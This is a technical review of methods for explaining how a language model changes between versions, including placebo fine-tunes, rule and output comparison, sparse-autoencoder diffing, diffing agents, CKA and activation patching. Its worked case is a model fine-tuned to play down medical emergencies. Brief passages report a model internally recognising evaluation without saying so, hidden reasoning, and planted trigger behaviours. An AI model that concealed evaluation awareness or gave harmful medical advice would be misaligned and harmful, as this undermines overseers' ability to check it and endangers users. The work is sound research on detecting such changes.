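The first group, comparability, concerns whether the two versions are compared fairly. *Aligned measurement* means giving both versions the same urgent prompts under the same settings. *Localization* means tying the change to a specific part of the network, such as one late layer, instead of reporting only that the model became less cautious. *Contrastive relevance* means favouring differences that accompany the change in behaviour. If the new version uses more bullet points in all its answers, even where its advice is as good as before, the bullet points probably don't explain the missed emergencies.

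A valid explanation must be both *robust* and *specific*. It is robust if it still holds when the prompts are reworded or the fine-tuning is repeated with a different seed. If "mild" gains the most influence in one run and "doctor" in the next, neither result is very trustworthy. An explanation is specific if it concerns this particular update and not fine-tuning in general.

Under actionability, *causal verifiability* requires a prediction that an experiment could refute, such as that restoring the old activations at one layer will bring back the urgent advice. *Operability* requires something the developer can use, such as a set of training examples to remove. The remedy should also leave other behaviour intact, so the repaired chatbot should not send everyone with a cold to hospital.

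The last group of requirements concerns monitoring. *Onset localization* means finding when the suspected cause first appeared during training. If missed emergencies rise at step 300 and the suspected feature appears only at step 500, the feature did not start the problem. *Traceability* means linking each claim to the data, prompts and settings behind it. *Clarity* means a hospital manager can understand the explanation and tell a correlation from a tested cause.

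Some of these requirements remain within reach of people who can only send prompts and read replies:

| Requirement | Without access to internals |
|---|---|
| Aligned measurement, robustness, clarity | Still achievable |
| Contrastive relevance | Achievable, but only by comparing inputs and outputs |
| Specificity, onset localization | Achievable if the developer provides a placebo model or intermediate checkpoints |
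| Localization, causal verifiability, operability | Much weaker: outsiders can identify the affected kinds of prompt, test changes of wording and adjust system prompts or guardrails |
| Traceability | Partial: outsiders can keep prompts, replies and version numbers, but need the developer to disclose training data |

Ciaperoni and colleagues say that an explanation should meet the ten requirements as far as possible, but they set no minimum standard for most of them. Two teams could therefore judge the same explanation of an update against the list and disagree about whether it was good enough.

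### Placebo fine-tunes

Showing that specific training content caused a change requires a separate experiment, because almost any further training can alter a model in ways unrelated to what its developers intended to teach. A placebo fine-tune serves as the control, like the placebo group in a drug trial. It starts from the same base model and uses the same training set-up, but leaves out the content suspected of causing the change.

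The effect specific to the update is its change minus the placebo's change:

$$[B(M_{\text{post}}) - B(M_{\text{pre}})] - [B(M_{\text{placebo}}) - B(M_{\text{pre}})] = B(M_{\text{post}}) - B(M_{\text{placebo}}).$$

Suppose the base model recommends urgent care on 90% of prompts, the updated model on 60% and the placebo on 70%. The update appears to lower the rate by 30 points, but the rate also falls by 20 under the placebo, which leaves 10 attributable to the suspect content. The base score cancels out of the final formula, but it is needed to show that the placebo changed the rate too.

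The choice of placebo determines which effect the comparison can isolate. If a model was fine-tuned on bad medical advice, comparing it with a placebo trained on good medical advice isolates the effect of the advice's quality. A placebo trained on creative writing controls for fine-tuning in general, but its training data differs in subject as well as quality. Ciaperoni and colleagues use both kinds, in different experiments.

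A placebo model, fine-tuned on creative writing, changed the conclusion of a test that used only the models' replies. The researchers added the words "but it's probably something serious" to 93 descriptions of emergencies. This made the original Llama-3.1-8B significantly more likely to recommend urgent care but had almost no effect on the version fine-tuned on bad advice. The placebo showed no significant response either, and the effect of the added words differed by only 3.2 points between the two fine-tuned versions. The test therefore doesn't show that the bad advice in particular made the model less responsive to alarming language.

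The experiment shows that a comparison with the original model alone is not enough to attribute the lost sensitivity to the bad advice. Ciaperoni and colleagues go slightly too far when they conclude that the loss is not specific to the medical fine-tuning. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −12.9 to 7.5 points, so a substantial specific effect is still possible.

A placebo fine-tune checks the claimed cause, but the explanation method may itself be unreliable. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) describes a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that predicted the emotional content, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. The paper notes that several popular interpretability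 methods, including sparse autoencoders, can similarly produce plausible explanations of untrained networks with random parameters.

When a team compares many features, it can mistake chance differences for real changes. If it tests 10,000 features that have not changed, with a 5% false-alarm rate for each, it should expect about 500 to look different. It can use a stricter test, or run the same comparison on two states that differ only by random seed and count how many features look different.

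### Three objections

Ciaperoni and colleagues consider the objection that evaluation is enough, because a developer can withdraw an update when tests detect a harmful shift, without explaining the shift. They reply that evaluation describes a problem without showing how to fix it or anticipate the next one. They are right about targeted repairs, but developers don't always need a targeted repair, as OpenAI's rollback of a GPT-4o update showed. They also don't test whether their explanations predict later shifts.

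A stronger reason to doubt evaluation is that a model's outputs may not show what matters. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a system to translate activations into readable text. When they used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, it helped reveal cases in which the model internally represented that it was being evaluated but did not say so. Lindsey adds that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Both findings are reasons to look inside models, but neither requires explaining a change.

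The audit of Opus 4.6 lends some support to another objection, that single-state methods are enough. Ciaperoni and colleagues answer with the underdetermination argument, which shows that the later state alone isn't enough to attribute a behaviour to an update. It doesn't show that finding or fixing a fault requires two states. On a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that agents given their translations outperformed the baselines and could succeed without seeing the model's training data. An auditor who discovers a dangerous behaviour this way has good reason to delay a release, whichever round of training produced the behaviour.

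The remaining objection is that researchers already compare states, so a new framework adds only formality. Ciaperoni and colleagues reply that without shared criteria, different methods can give plausible but incompatible results. The thousands of spurious features in Minder and colleagues' comparison show that the danger is real. But Minder and colleagues found and largely corrected the fault with ordinary checks from existing research, before this framework appeared. Ciaperoni and colleagues also build their own demonstrations from existing tools, and they describe the framework as a standard for judging and reporting results, for example to regulators, not as a replacement for those tools. Their reply is a persuasive case for common standards, but they offer no evidence yet that teams who follow the ten requirements reach more accurate explanations than teams who don't.

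## Comparing what two versions do

The most direct way to look for a change is to give both versions of a model the same inputs and compare the outputs, which even outsiders can do. The results are hard to summarise, because two versions of a chatbot may respond slightly differently to every one of a thousand prompts, and most of those differences will not matter. Researchers first worked on the easier case of classifiers, whose outputs are labels that a program can count.

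### Equal accuracy, different errors

Suppose two versions of a loan classifier each get 900 of 1,000 test cases right:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 820 | 80 |
| **Old version wrong** | 80 | 20 |

Both versions are 90% accurate, but they give different answers for 160 applicants. If their errors did not overlap, they would disagree on 200. In general, two yes-or-no classifiers with the same accuracy $a$, where $a$ is at least 50%, can disagree on any share of cases from zero to $2(1-a)$.

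*What Changed?* (Nair, Mattetti and colleagues, 2021) cites a model that predicted which hospital patients would be readmitted. Its users had learned to trust it for elderly patients, on whom it was very accurate. An update raised the model's overall accuracy but introduced errors for elderly patients, so the users' decisions could have become worse.

### Describing two classifiers with rules

A table of counts shows how many cases changed, but not what kinds of cases they were. Nair and colleagues describe each version with a short set of rules and then compare the rules. Their method applies to two-label classifiers for tabular data.

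The method first runs the old version on its training data and records its predictions. An algorithm then looks for a few rules that reproduce those predictions, whether or not the predictions are correct. Each rule joins several conditions with "and", and the answer is yes if any rule holds. For a dataset of mushrooms, one rule was enough: a mushroom is poisonous if it has an odour other than almond or anise. That rule gives the right answer for 98.5% of the training data.

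The algorithm chooses the rules that minimise

$$\sum_{i \in P} \xi_i + \sum_{i \in Z} \sum_{k \in K_i} w_k.$$

$P$ contains the cases that the model labels yes, and $Z$ those it labels no. $K_i$ is the set of possible rules that case $i$ satisfies, and $w_k$ is 1 if the algorithm selects rule $k$ and 0 otherwise. $\xi_i$ is 1 if no selected rule covers case $i$. The first sum counts the yes cases that the selected rules miss, and the second counts the selected rules that wrongly cover a no case. A limit on the total number of conditions keeps the rule set short.

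Running the same search on the new version could produce very different rules even if little had changed, because correlated variables can replace each other in a rule. Nair and colleagues therefore add a step they call grounding, which applies a penalty of $c_u n$ for each old rule that the new set leaves out, where $n$ is the number of cases. With 10,000 cases and $c_u = 0.001$, the search drops an old rule only if doing so avoids more than ten errors.

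The last step pairs each old rule with the most similar new one. One measure of similarity looks at the cases that two rules cover:

$$S(r_1, r_2) = \frac{|X(r_1) \cap X(r_2)|}{|X(r_1) \cup X(r_2)|},$$

where $X(r)$ is the set of cases that satisfy rule $r$. The other measure looks at the conditions themselves. Two conditions score 1 if they are identical, 0.5 if only the value differs, 0.25 if they apply different comparisons to the same variable, and 0 if the variables differ. Take "over 26 with a master's degree" and "under 26 with a master's degree". Nobody satisfies both, so the first measure gives 0. On the second, the degree scores 1 and the age 0.25. Doubling the total and dividing by the four conditions gives 0.625. Which measure is more useful depends on whether someone wants to know who is affected or how the policy reads.

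An algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total similarity $z$. For sets of $m$ and $n$ rules, the overall score is $2z/(m+n)$, so unpaired rules lower it.

To test the method, Nair and colleagues picked a rule, flipped the labels of some training cases that only this rule covered, and retrained the model. They did this with seven datasets and three types of classifier. When they flipped most of the labels and kept the grounding penalty small, the comparison identified the altered rule in almost every case. With a large penalty, old rules remained even when the data no longer supported them, which hid the change.

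They also compared two types of model, a random forest and gradient-boosted trees, that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Their accuracies were close, at 80% and 84%, but their rule sets had a similarity of only 0.44. The forest had two rules, which both matched rules from the boosted trees, but the boosted trees had four more with no counterpart. This difference in number accounts for most of the low score, since two rules compared with six can't score above 0.5 even if both pairs match perfectly. The result also depends on how well the rules describe the models. The forest's rules reproduced only 81% of its predictions, against 94% for the boosted trees, so the forest may treat some of the groups described by the four unmatched rules in the same way, even though its own rules don't include them.

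Other tools rely on the user to compare models visually. Manifold plots cases by how two models performed on them. A user can select the cases that only one model got right and see which input variables distinguish them. DeepCompare shows where two neural networks' results differ and links their mistakes to the neurons that were active. CrossCheck adds linked charts to a computational notebook, so that selecting one model's errors in one chart shows how other models labelled the same cases. For image classifiers, IMACS groups similar image patches and shows how much each group contributes to each model's predictions.

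### From labels to free text

Two versions of a chatbot can be compared by describing how their answers differ in a sentence, such as "the new version is more formal", and testing it on further pairs of answers. Such a sentence is the nearest equivalent of a rule, since the answers have no fixed labels to count and no columns from which to build rules. Most recent methods use one language model to propose these sentences and another, as an LLM judge, to test them.

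Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024) call these differences "vibes" in *VibeCheck*. GPT-4o reads a few prompts with both models' answers and proposes scales, such as formal to friendly. Two other language models then judge which answer in each new pair is higher on the scale. Each judge sees the pair twice with the order swapped, and if its verdict depends on the order, the pair counts as a tie. A pair scores 1 if the first model's answer is higher, −1 if the second model's is, and 0 for a tie. The average over all pairs measures how well the scale separates the models. If the first model's answers are friendlier on 60 prompts out of 100, less friendly on 20 and tied on 20, the score is 0.4. VibeCheck discards scales that score below 0.05.

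It also discards scales on which the judges rarely agree. The measure here is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is how often the judges agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. Judges who agree on 70% of pairs when chance would produce 50% have a kappa of 0.4, and the minimum is 0.2. GPT-4o then studies the pairs that the remaining scales could not attribute to the right model and proposes new ones.

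The resulting scales identified which model wrote an answer with 80% accuracy on conversations with Llama 3 70B and GPT-4, but predicted which answer the user preferred with only 61% accuracy. Many of the differences between two models may therefore matter little to users.

Dunlap and colleagues also compared VibeCheck's findings with those of 200 people who had compared GPT-3.5's answers with human ones. VibeCheck found most of the ten differences that these people had listed, but missed that GPT-3.5 may invent facts and that it keeps to the literal question. Dunlap and colleagues suspect that the GPT model proposing the differences shares these weaknesses. The method may therefore miss faults that two versions share with the proposing model, which is a serious limitation for anyone checking an update.

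### Two ways to find differences in answers

Kempf and colleagues compared a modified version of this approach with one based on sparse autoencoders. Both need only the two models' answers to a shared set of prompts. The approach based on a language model has four steps:

1. For each prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash lists the differences between the two answers and notes which model shows each property more strongly.
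2. A program removes the models' names, so that "A is wordier" and "B is wordier" end up together. It then converts each description into a vector and groups similar ones.
3. Gemini summarises each group as one testable hypothesis, such as "provides short and concise answers".
4. The program restores the names and assigns the hypothesis to the model that most of the descriptions pointed to. If that model accounts for less than 65% of them, the program discards the group.

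StringSight, a free tool for comparing models or checkpoints, packages a similar sequence of extracting, grouping and counting.

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the alternative, which feeds every answer to a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, used only to read them. An SAE attached to one of its layers has about 65,000 features, most with a short label such as "mentions of dogs". For each answer, a program records which features became active on at least one token. It then calculates the percentage of each model's answers in which each feature appears and ranks the features by the difference. If a feature for asking clarifying questions appears in 30% of the new version's answers and 10% of the old version's, its difference is 20 percentage points. A language model relabels the top features and turns them into hypotheses.

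Kempf and colleagues changed this procedure by giving the reader model the prompt as well as the answer, because "Yes, you should do it" means different things after "Should I help my friend?" and "Should I hurt my friend?" They still counted only the features active on the answer.

Jiang and colleagues used the method to compare five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5. Each generation gave more nuanced explanations that mentioned trade-offs, and from GPT-4.1 onwards the models began to offer personalised follow-ups.

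In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues also looked for the cause of a behaviour, this time in Tulu 3, a chat model fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B. In a sample of its fine-tuning data, they noticed that answers to mathematical prompts often contained "I hope it is correct". They wrote new prompts and found that Tulu had learned the phrase, which Meta's own chat version of Llama never used. Tulu used it most on problems with several parts and a named character, including some programming problems. The match between the data and the behaviour is strong evidence that the phrase came from the fine-tuning data, though they did not retrain the model without those examples.

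### How often a difference appears, and how reliably

To test a hypothesis, Kempf and colleagues show a judge a new prompt and both answers in random order. The judge decides which answer fits the hypothesis better, or that neither does, without knowing which model the hypothesis refers to. The verdict $J(h, t_i)$ for hypothesis $h$ on test case $t_i$ is 1 if the judge picks the expected model, −1 if it picks the other one, and 0 if it picks neither. For $n$ test cases, the frequency and accuracy of the hypothesis are

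$$f(h) = \frac{|\{i : J(h,t_i) \neq 0\}|}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{acc}(h) = \frac{|\{i : J(h,t_i) = 1\}|}{|\{i : J(h,t_i) \neq 0\}|}.$$

Frequency measures how often the behaviour appears, and accuracy measures how often, when it appears, it points to the right model. An accuracy of 50% is no better than chance.

Jiang and colleagues had used a single score, roughly the share of cases that support a hypothesis minus the share that contradict it. In Kempf and colleagues' notation this equals

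$$f(h) \cdot (2\,\mathrm{acc}(h) - 1).$$

Two hypotheses tested on 500 pairs of answers can get the same score for different reasons. One applies to 50 pairs and is right every time, so its score is 50/500, or 0.1. The other applies to all 500 and is right on 275 and wrong on 225, so its score is (275 − 225)/500, which is also 0.1. The first describes a rare but completely reliable difference, which a safety team would probably want to know about, while the second describes a slight tendency across all the pairs.

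### What the comparisons found

Kempf and colleagues used 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations to generate hypotheses and a separate 500 to test them. They first compared the small Qwen model with a version of it fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Both methods revealed that the fine-tuned model gave harmful advice. The language-model method's hypothesis, "provides advice that is unethical, dangerous, or harmful", was 100% accurate but had a frequency of only 3.4%.

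The harmful-advice hypothesis applied to 17 of the 500 test pairs and pointed to the fine-tuned model in all 17. With so few pairs, its true accuracy could still be about 80%. The hypothesis that the fine-tuned model gives shorter answers had an accuracy of 94.2% and a frequency of 82.6%. Its combined score is 0.73, compared with 0.034 for harmful advice. Frequency and accuracy are worth reporting separately because a list sorted by the combined score would put the more dangerous change far down.

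The fine-tuned model's answers were in fact shorter, averaging 68.1 tokens compared with 495.8 for the original. Only the language-model method identified this change. The SAE method instead found that the fine-tuned model promoted "aggressive, high-impact, or rapid growth strategies", which is closer to the financial content of the training data.

The second comparison was between a stable release of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and a newer preview, with no planted behaviour to find. Both methods detected changes that Google had not documented. Kempf and colleagues checked two of these changes by searching for their formatting marks. Tables appeared in 0.7% of the stable version's answers and 13.9% of the preview's, and equations rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. The language-model method described the preview as using tables "to present organized and structured information", while the SAE method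 identified the pipe and hyphen characters that make up a table.

The two methods performed about equally well on accuracy and frequency, but the language model's hypotheses were more abstract throughout. Jiang and colleagues had found that SAEs uncovered larger differences than language models did, at between a half and an eighth of the cost. These results conflict less than they seem to, because Kempf and colleagues had improved the language-model method and measured success differently. The SAE method is also useful for comparing many versions because it processes each answer only once.

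Both methods did worse on the Gemini releases than on the models fine-tuned with planted behaviours. On the Gemini releases, hypotheses from the language-model method were 63.4% accurate on average and those from the SAE method 72.3%, compared with more than 87% for both methods on the fine-tuned models. Ordinary updates are probably more like the Gemini releases, so results from models with planted behaviours may overstate how well these methods work in practice.

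### A difference that did not show

The hardest case was the model organism fine-tuned from Gemma 2 9B to assume its user is female. Neither method found this assumption. Both instead reported that the model gave shorter answers and sometimes repeated itself, and the language-model method also reported that the model invented facts. These differences are real side effects of the fine-tuning.

Kempf and colleagues then checked whether the methods had missed the behaviour or whether it had hardly occurred. The fine-tuning had worked, because the model did assume a female user on prompts such as "What should I wear to a wedding?" But a language model rated only 57 of the 1,000 prompts as likely to bring out this assumption. The researchers collected 200 answers from each version to each of these 57 prompts. Fewer than 7% of either version's answers assumed a female user, and the original model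 appeared to do so slightly more often. A larger set of 513 suitable prompts also showed no significant difference.

The behaviour did surface occasionally. When asked for an article on staying safe in Morocco, the fine-tuned model addressed the reader as a woman in 30% of its answers. But across all the prompts, a comparison of outputs could find almost nothing. Prompts about clothes or dating might have revealed the assumption that the reader was a woman, but someone would have had to suspect it to choose those prompts. Kocher and colleagues point out that methods that use the models' token scores can sometimes detect a change before it appears in the text.

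### Choosing the prompts

A random sample of prompts can also miss rare behaviours. If a behaviour appears on one prompt in a thousand, a random sample of 1,000 prompts has a 37% chance of containing no example of it. Even one or two examples would probably be too few for a method that groups similar differences, because it needs several to form a group.

One solution is to let a language model write the prompts as it goes. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes an agent that sends prompts to two models, reads the answers and decides what to try next. The agent has ten turns and can request up to five answers from each model at a time. Its instructions are to assume that the models are identical until it has strong evidence that they differ, and to look for prompts on which its hypothesis fails.

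As a control, the researchers gave the agent two copies of the same model, and it rarely reported a difference. They then planted rules such as "never use the letter e" that applied only when the prompt met a certain condition, for example containing quotation marks. The agent was better at identifying the behaviour than at identifying the condition that triggered it.

The researchers also compared the agent that could question both versions with an agent that could question only one model. In one test, they made a model reverse its usual indentation in Python code whenever the prompt mentioned an animal. The agent with both versions noticed that one used two spaces and the other four, although it missed the connection with animals. The single-model agent reported instead that the dogs and cats in the model's stories were all called Barnaby. Two-space indentation is easy to overlook without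 seeing a version that indents differently. The agent with both versions almost always did better, which is stronger evidence for comparing states than the argument from underdetermination, at least for subtle changes.

The agent compared real releases and found differences that few fixed sets of prompts would reveal. Gemini 3 Flash could write a text of exactly 37 words, which Gemini 2.5 Flash often failed to do. When asked for a story about a "brave" member of some profession, Gemini 3 Flash always chose a male hero and often named him Elias Thorne. Google DeepMind checked several findings by hand but did not measure how many held on new prompts. The agent failed to find the assumption about gender planted in Gemma. The researchers suspect that models fine-tuned for such experiments are often "slightly 'lobotomized'", and that this more obvious damage makes the planted behaviour harder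 to notice.

A team can also look for categories of prompts that two models respond to differently. *PromptSplit* (2026) does this for generative models, whether or not their responses differ in quality.

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) divides a fixed set of prompts into groups on related subjects. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and proposes one hypothesis. Another model then scores how well single answers to new prompts from the group fit the hypothesis. It isn't shown which version produced them. A statistical test checks whether the scores separate the two versions. Because there are many hypotheses, a correction keeps the expected share of false ones among those accepted to 5%.

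They tested the method by secretly instructing a model to adopt one of 36 personas, four times each, and the method recovered the persona every time. They then compared three pairs of real models. The first pair was a Llama model before and after training on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. The second was a model before and after researchers edited ten facts directly in its parameters, and the third was a model before and after fine-tuning to forget Harry Potter. The table gives the average number of hypotheses that passed the test over three runs.

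| Change to the model | Statements about personality and values (of 135) | Text completions (of 50) | Questions about misconceptions (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Forgetting Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.67 |

The Harry Potter model seems to have no side effects when tested on statements about personality. On the text completions, it left more answers blank and made more factual errors, though the effect was mild. Someone who had used only the personality statements would have reported no side effects.

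As a stranger side effect, the edited model often drifted towards the politics of Belarus, Albania and the Soviet Union, even when the prompt was about an entertainer. One of the ten edits concerned Tirana, the capital of Albania, so Pope and colleagues suspect that the edits spilled over into other subjects. They could test this by editing ten facts about South America instead and checking whether the model then drifted towards that region. A standard test of the model's yes-or-no answers had shown almost no change.

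A hypothesis can pass the statistical test by helping to tell the two versions apart, even if parts of it are false. Pope and colleagues' method tends to combine several differences in one long sentence, and such a sentence can pass because one half is right.

Fixed tests are still the better choice when a team knows what it wants to measure. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* examined which stage of training gives Gemini its safety-related behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned pretraining-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash to imitate example responses, then compared them with the finished products on tests of ethical dilemmas, refusals and cheating at programming tasks, and on 50,000 user prompts. The scores were very similar, which suggests that later stages such as reinforcement learning contributed little to these behaviours.

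### How far to trust the judge

All the open-ended methods rely on LLM judges, which are sometimes inconsistent. When Kempf and colleagues looked for assumptions about gender, their judge labeled one answer about packing for Morocco as assuming a female user and another as not, although both advised modest clothing "especially for women". Two versions of the judge also differed on which Gemma model made the assumption more often in English.

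Random mistakes do less harm to a comparison than one might expect. Suppose a judge recognises a behaviour in a share $s$ of the answers that contain it, and wrongly reports it in a share $e$ of those that do not. If the true rates in two versions are $p_A$ and $p_B$, the difference the judge reports will on average be

$$(s - e)(p_A - p_B).$$

With $s = 0.8$ and $e = 0.05$, a true difference of 8 points shrinks to 6. Such a judge makes real differences harder to detect but does not create false ones.

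This holds only if the judge makes the same mistakes on both versions, and often it may not. A 500-token answer gives the judge far more chances to raise a false alarm than a 70-token one, and the two Qwen models' answers differed in length by about that much. A judge might also be more lenient towards a style like its own. Swapping the order of the answers and using judges from different companies reduce some of these biases, but neither corrects for length.

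A team can check the judge against people, as Pope and colleagues did when they measured whether hypotheses matched the planted personas. Their judge agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another. Counting the behaviour directly with a program is better still where that is possible, as Kempf and colleagues did for answer lengths, tables and equations. A program can't count harmful advice this way, so somebody would have to read the 17 pairs.

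## Finding where two states differ and testing the cause

Comparing replies can show that a new version behaves differently, but not which part of the network is responsible. A researcher with both versions' parameters can look for where their activations diverge and then intervene there. Ciaperoni and colleagues did this with a model they had fine-tuned on bad medical advice, applying six methods to the same pair of states.

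### The medical fine-tuning experiment

Ciaperoni and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a chat model from Alibaba with half a billion parameters and 24 layers. Following Turner and colleagues, they fine-tuned it with LoRA on medical answers that play down symptoms and discourage timely care. They also trained a placebo from the same base model with the same LoRA settings, but on correct medical advice.

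The researchers tested the models on 150 medical prompts, 93 of which describe an emergency. They measured the share of these 93 prompts on which each model recommended urgent care, using a program that searches each reply for phrases from a fixed list. The base model recommended urgent care on 27 prompts (29.0%) and the fine-tuned model on 10 (10.8%), a fall of 18.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.6 to 29.0). Repeating the fine-tuning with three seeds gave rates between 8.6% and 10.8%.

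The placebo model recommended urgent care on 34 prompts (36.6%), which is 7.5 percentage points above the base model (interval −4.3 to 18.3), so the rise could be chance. The model trained on bad advice was 25.8 points below the placebo (interval 14.0 to 37.6), which is strong evidence that the bad advice caused the fall. This comparison does not show how the training changed the network.

By this count, even the base model missed 66 of the 93 emergencies, either because a model this small gives poor emergency advice or because the list of phrases fails to match some good replies. This weakens the measure, because fine-tuning could turn only 27 successes into failures and every later result depends on changes in about a dozen prompts.

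### Which words in the prompt gained influence

The first method scores each word of a prompt by its contribution to the reply. Ciaperoni and colleagues used integrated gradients, which starts from a blank prompt $x'$, with every word's vector set to zero, and fades in the real prompt $x$. Along the way it adds up how strongly each part of the input pushes the score $F$ of the reply:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt.$$

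A word's score is the sum of the numbers in its vector. The researchers calculated each word's score in both states and subtracted the base model's score from the fine-tuned model's.

In the example prompt, "headache" had the highest score in the fine-tuned model, but it had mattered to the base model too. The score for "mild" increased the most in all three fine-tuning runs. Someone who examined only the fine-tuned model would have wrongly picked "headache".

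This is consistent with the idea that the fine-tuned model gives too much weight to reassuring words, but it is weak evidence for it. A sensible doctor also pays attention to "mild", so a higher score is not a fault in itself. If the researchers scored each state on its own reply, part of the difference in scores may also come from differences between the replies. A direct test would be to delete "mild" from many prompts and measure whether the gap in urgent advice narrows. Ciaperoni and colleagues did not report such a test, and they describe the result as correlational.

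### Where the activations diverge

Researchers often compare two states' activations layer by layer to find where in the network the states differ. Subtracting the activations directly can show misleading differences when the network's internal directions drift. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), a measure that is unaffected by many such shifts. For the same set of inputs, CKA compares which ones lie close together and which lie far apart in each state.

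Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the two states' activations, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, after subtracting every column's average. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score lies between 0 and 1. Rotating all of a state's activations, or multiplying them all by the same number, leaves it unchanged.

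As a small example, take four prompts and two neurons. In the earlier state, the first neuron is 1 for chest complaints and −1 for skin complaints, and the second is 1 for urgent cases and −1 for the rest. In the later state, the second neuron has gone silent:

$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1\\ 1 & -1\\ -1 & 1\\ -1 & -1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad Y = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0\\ 1 & 0\\ -1 & 0\\ -1 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

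The numerator is 16 and the denominator is $\sqrt{32}\times 4$, so CKA is about 0.71. If the two neurons had only swapped roles, CKA would be 1.

In the medical experiment, the early layers of the two states were very similar. The last three layers diverged, most of all layer 22, the first of the three. Rewording the prompts or changing the fine-tuning seed gave almost the same pattern of similarity across layers (a correlation of 0.99 in both cases), so the dip at layer 22 is reproducible. But layer 22 may not be where the behaviour changed, because CKA doesn't measure how the model uses its activations.

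### How CKA can mislead

The same four prompts show one of the problems, which is that large activations dominate the score. Suppose the first neuron takes the values 10 and −10 instead of 1 and −1, and the second still goes silent. The later state has lost all information about urgency, as before, but CKA is now 0.99995. The problem also arises outside toy examples. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, cite work by Ding and colleagues in which removing low-variance directions made the activations much less useful to a classifier but hardly affected CKA.

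CKA can also fall when little of importance has changed. Davari and colleagues proved that moving some of the points far enough in one direction lowers the score, even if a single classifier still sorts both sets of points correctly. Moving just one point out of 10,000 can have this effect if it moves far enough. They then retrained an image classifier to change the CKA scores between its layers while keeping its outputs. They could make all the layers look alike or all look different, and accuracy fell only from 85.9% to about 85.4%. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't aim to change CKA scores, but the experiment shows that models can behave almost identically despite having very different CKA scores between their layers.

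Another problem is having too few inputs. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, showed that ordinary CKA approaches 1 for unrelated random numbers when there are far more columns than rows. With $N$ rows and $P$ columns in both matrices, the approximation they give simplifies to

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{random}} \approx \frac{P}{P+N+1}.$$

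The small Qwen model has 896 numbers in each activation. Ciaperoni and colleagues averaged CKA scores over prompts, so each score in the average may come from the tokens of a single prompt. For a 40-token prompt, random numbers would score about 0.96, and averaging over more prompts would not lower that. Since every layer has the same width, this inflation is more likely to flatten the scores across layers than to create a dip at layer 22. But it makes the high scores in the early layers weaker evidence of similarity.

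Debiased CKA leaves out each input's product with itself, because these products cause most of the inflation. When Murphy and colleagues compared image networks with brain recordings, the debiased score was zero for random data and for recordings matched to the wrong images, while ordinary CKA stayed high. Anyone comparing two models could run the same kind of check by shuffling one state's rows, which takes little compute.

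*Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) shows that no estimator of CKA is unbiased and studies a related distance that has an unbiased estimator. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which re-examines the claim that large models converge on similar internal representations, notes that existing corrections to CKA do not apply to other measures. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) argues that the choice of what to compare matters more than the choice of measure. In the medical case, for example, one could compare activations on the prompts, which are the same for both states, or on the replies, which differ.

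No measure that uses only activations can capture everything that training changes. In *The Geometry of Updates*, Sweeney (2026) proved that two tasks can involve identical activations and still update the output layer's parameters in perpendicular directions, because the updates also depend on the errors at the output. In one of his tests, the tasks shared a prompt but required different answer words. Activation similarity identified the best task to train on first 20% of the time, no better than chance. A measure that included the errors did so 66.7% of the time.

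Davari and colleagues recommend using several similarity measures together. Even when the measures agree on where two states differ, that location is only a candidate and needs to be tested with an experiment.

### Patching one state's activations into the other

Ciaperoni and colleagues tested layer 22 by activation patching. At each step of generating a reply, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activation at that layer with the base model's and ran the last two layers as usual. If the difference at layer 22 contributes to the missed emergencies, the patch should restore some urgent advice.

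They also patched in the reverse direction and ran two controls. One patched layer 3, where the states hardly differ, and the other applied the layer 22 patch to the placebo model.

| Model | Patch | Urgent care recommended (of 93) | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | None | 27 | 29.0% |
| Bad advice | None | 10 | 10.8% |
| Bad advice | Base activations at layer 22 | 21 | 22.6% |
| Bad advice | Base activations at layer 3 | 7 | 7.5% |
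| Base | Bad-advice activations at layer 22 | 10 | 10.8% |
| Placebo | None | 34 | 36.6% |
| Placebo | Base activations at layer 22 | 26 | 28.0% |

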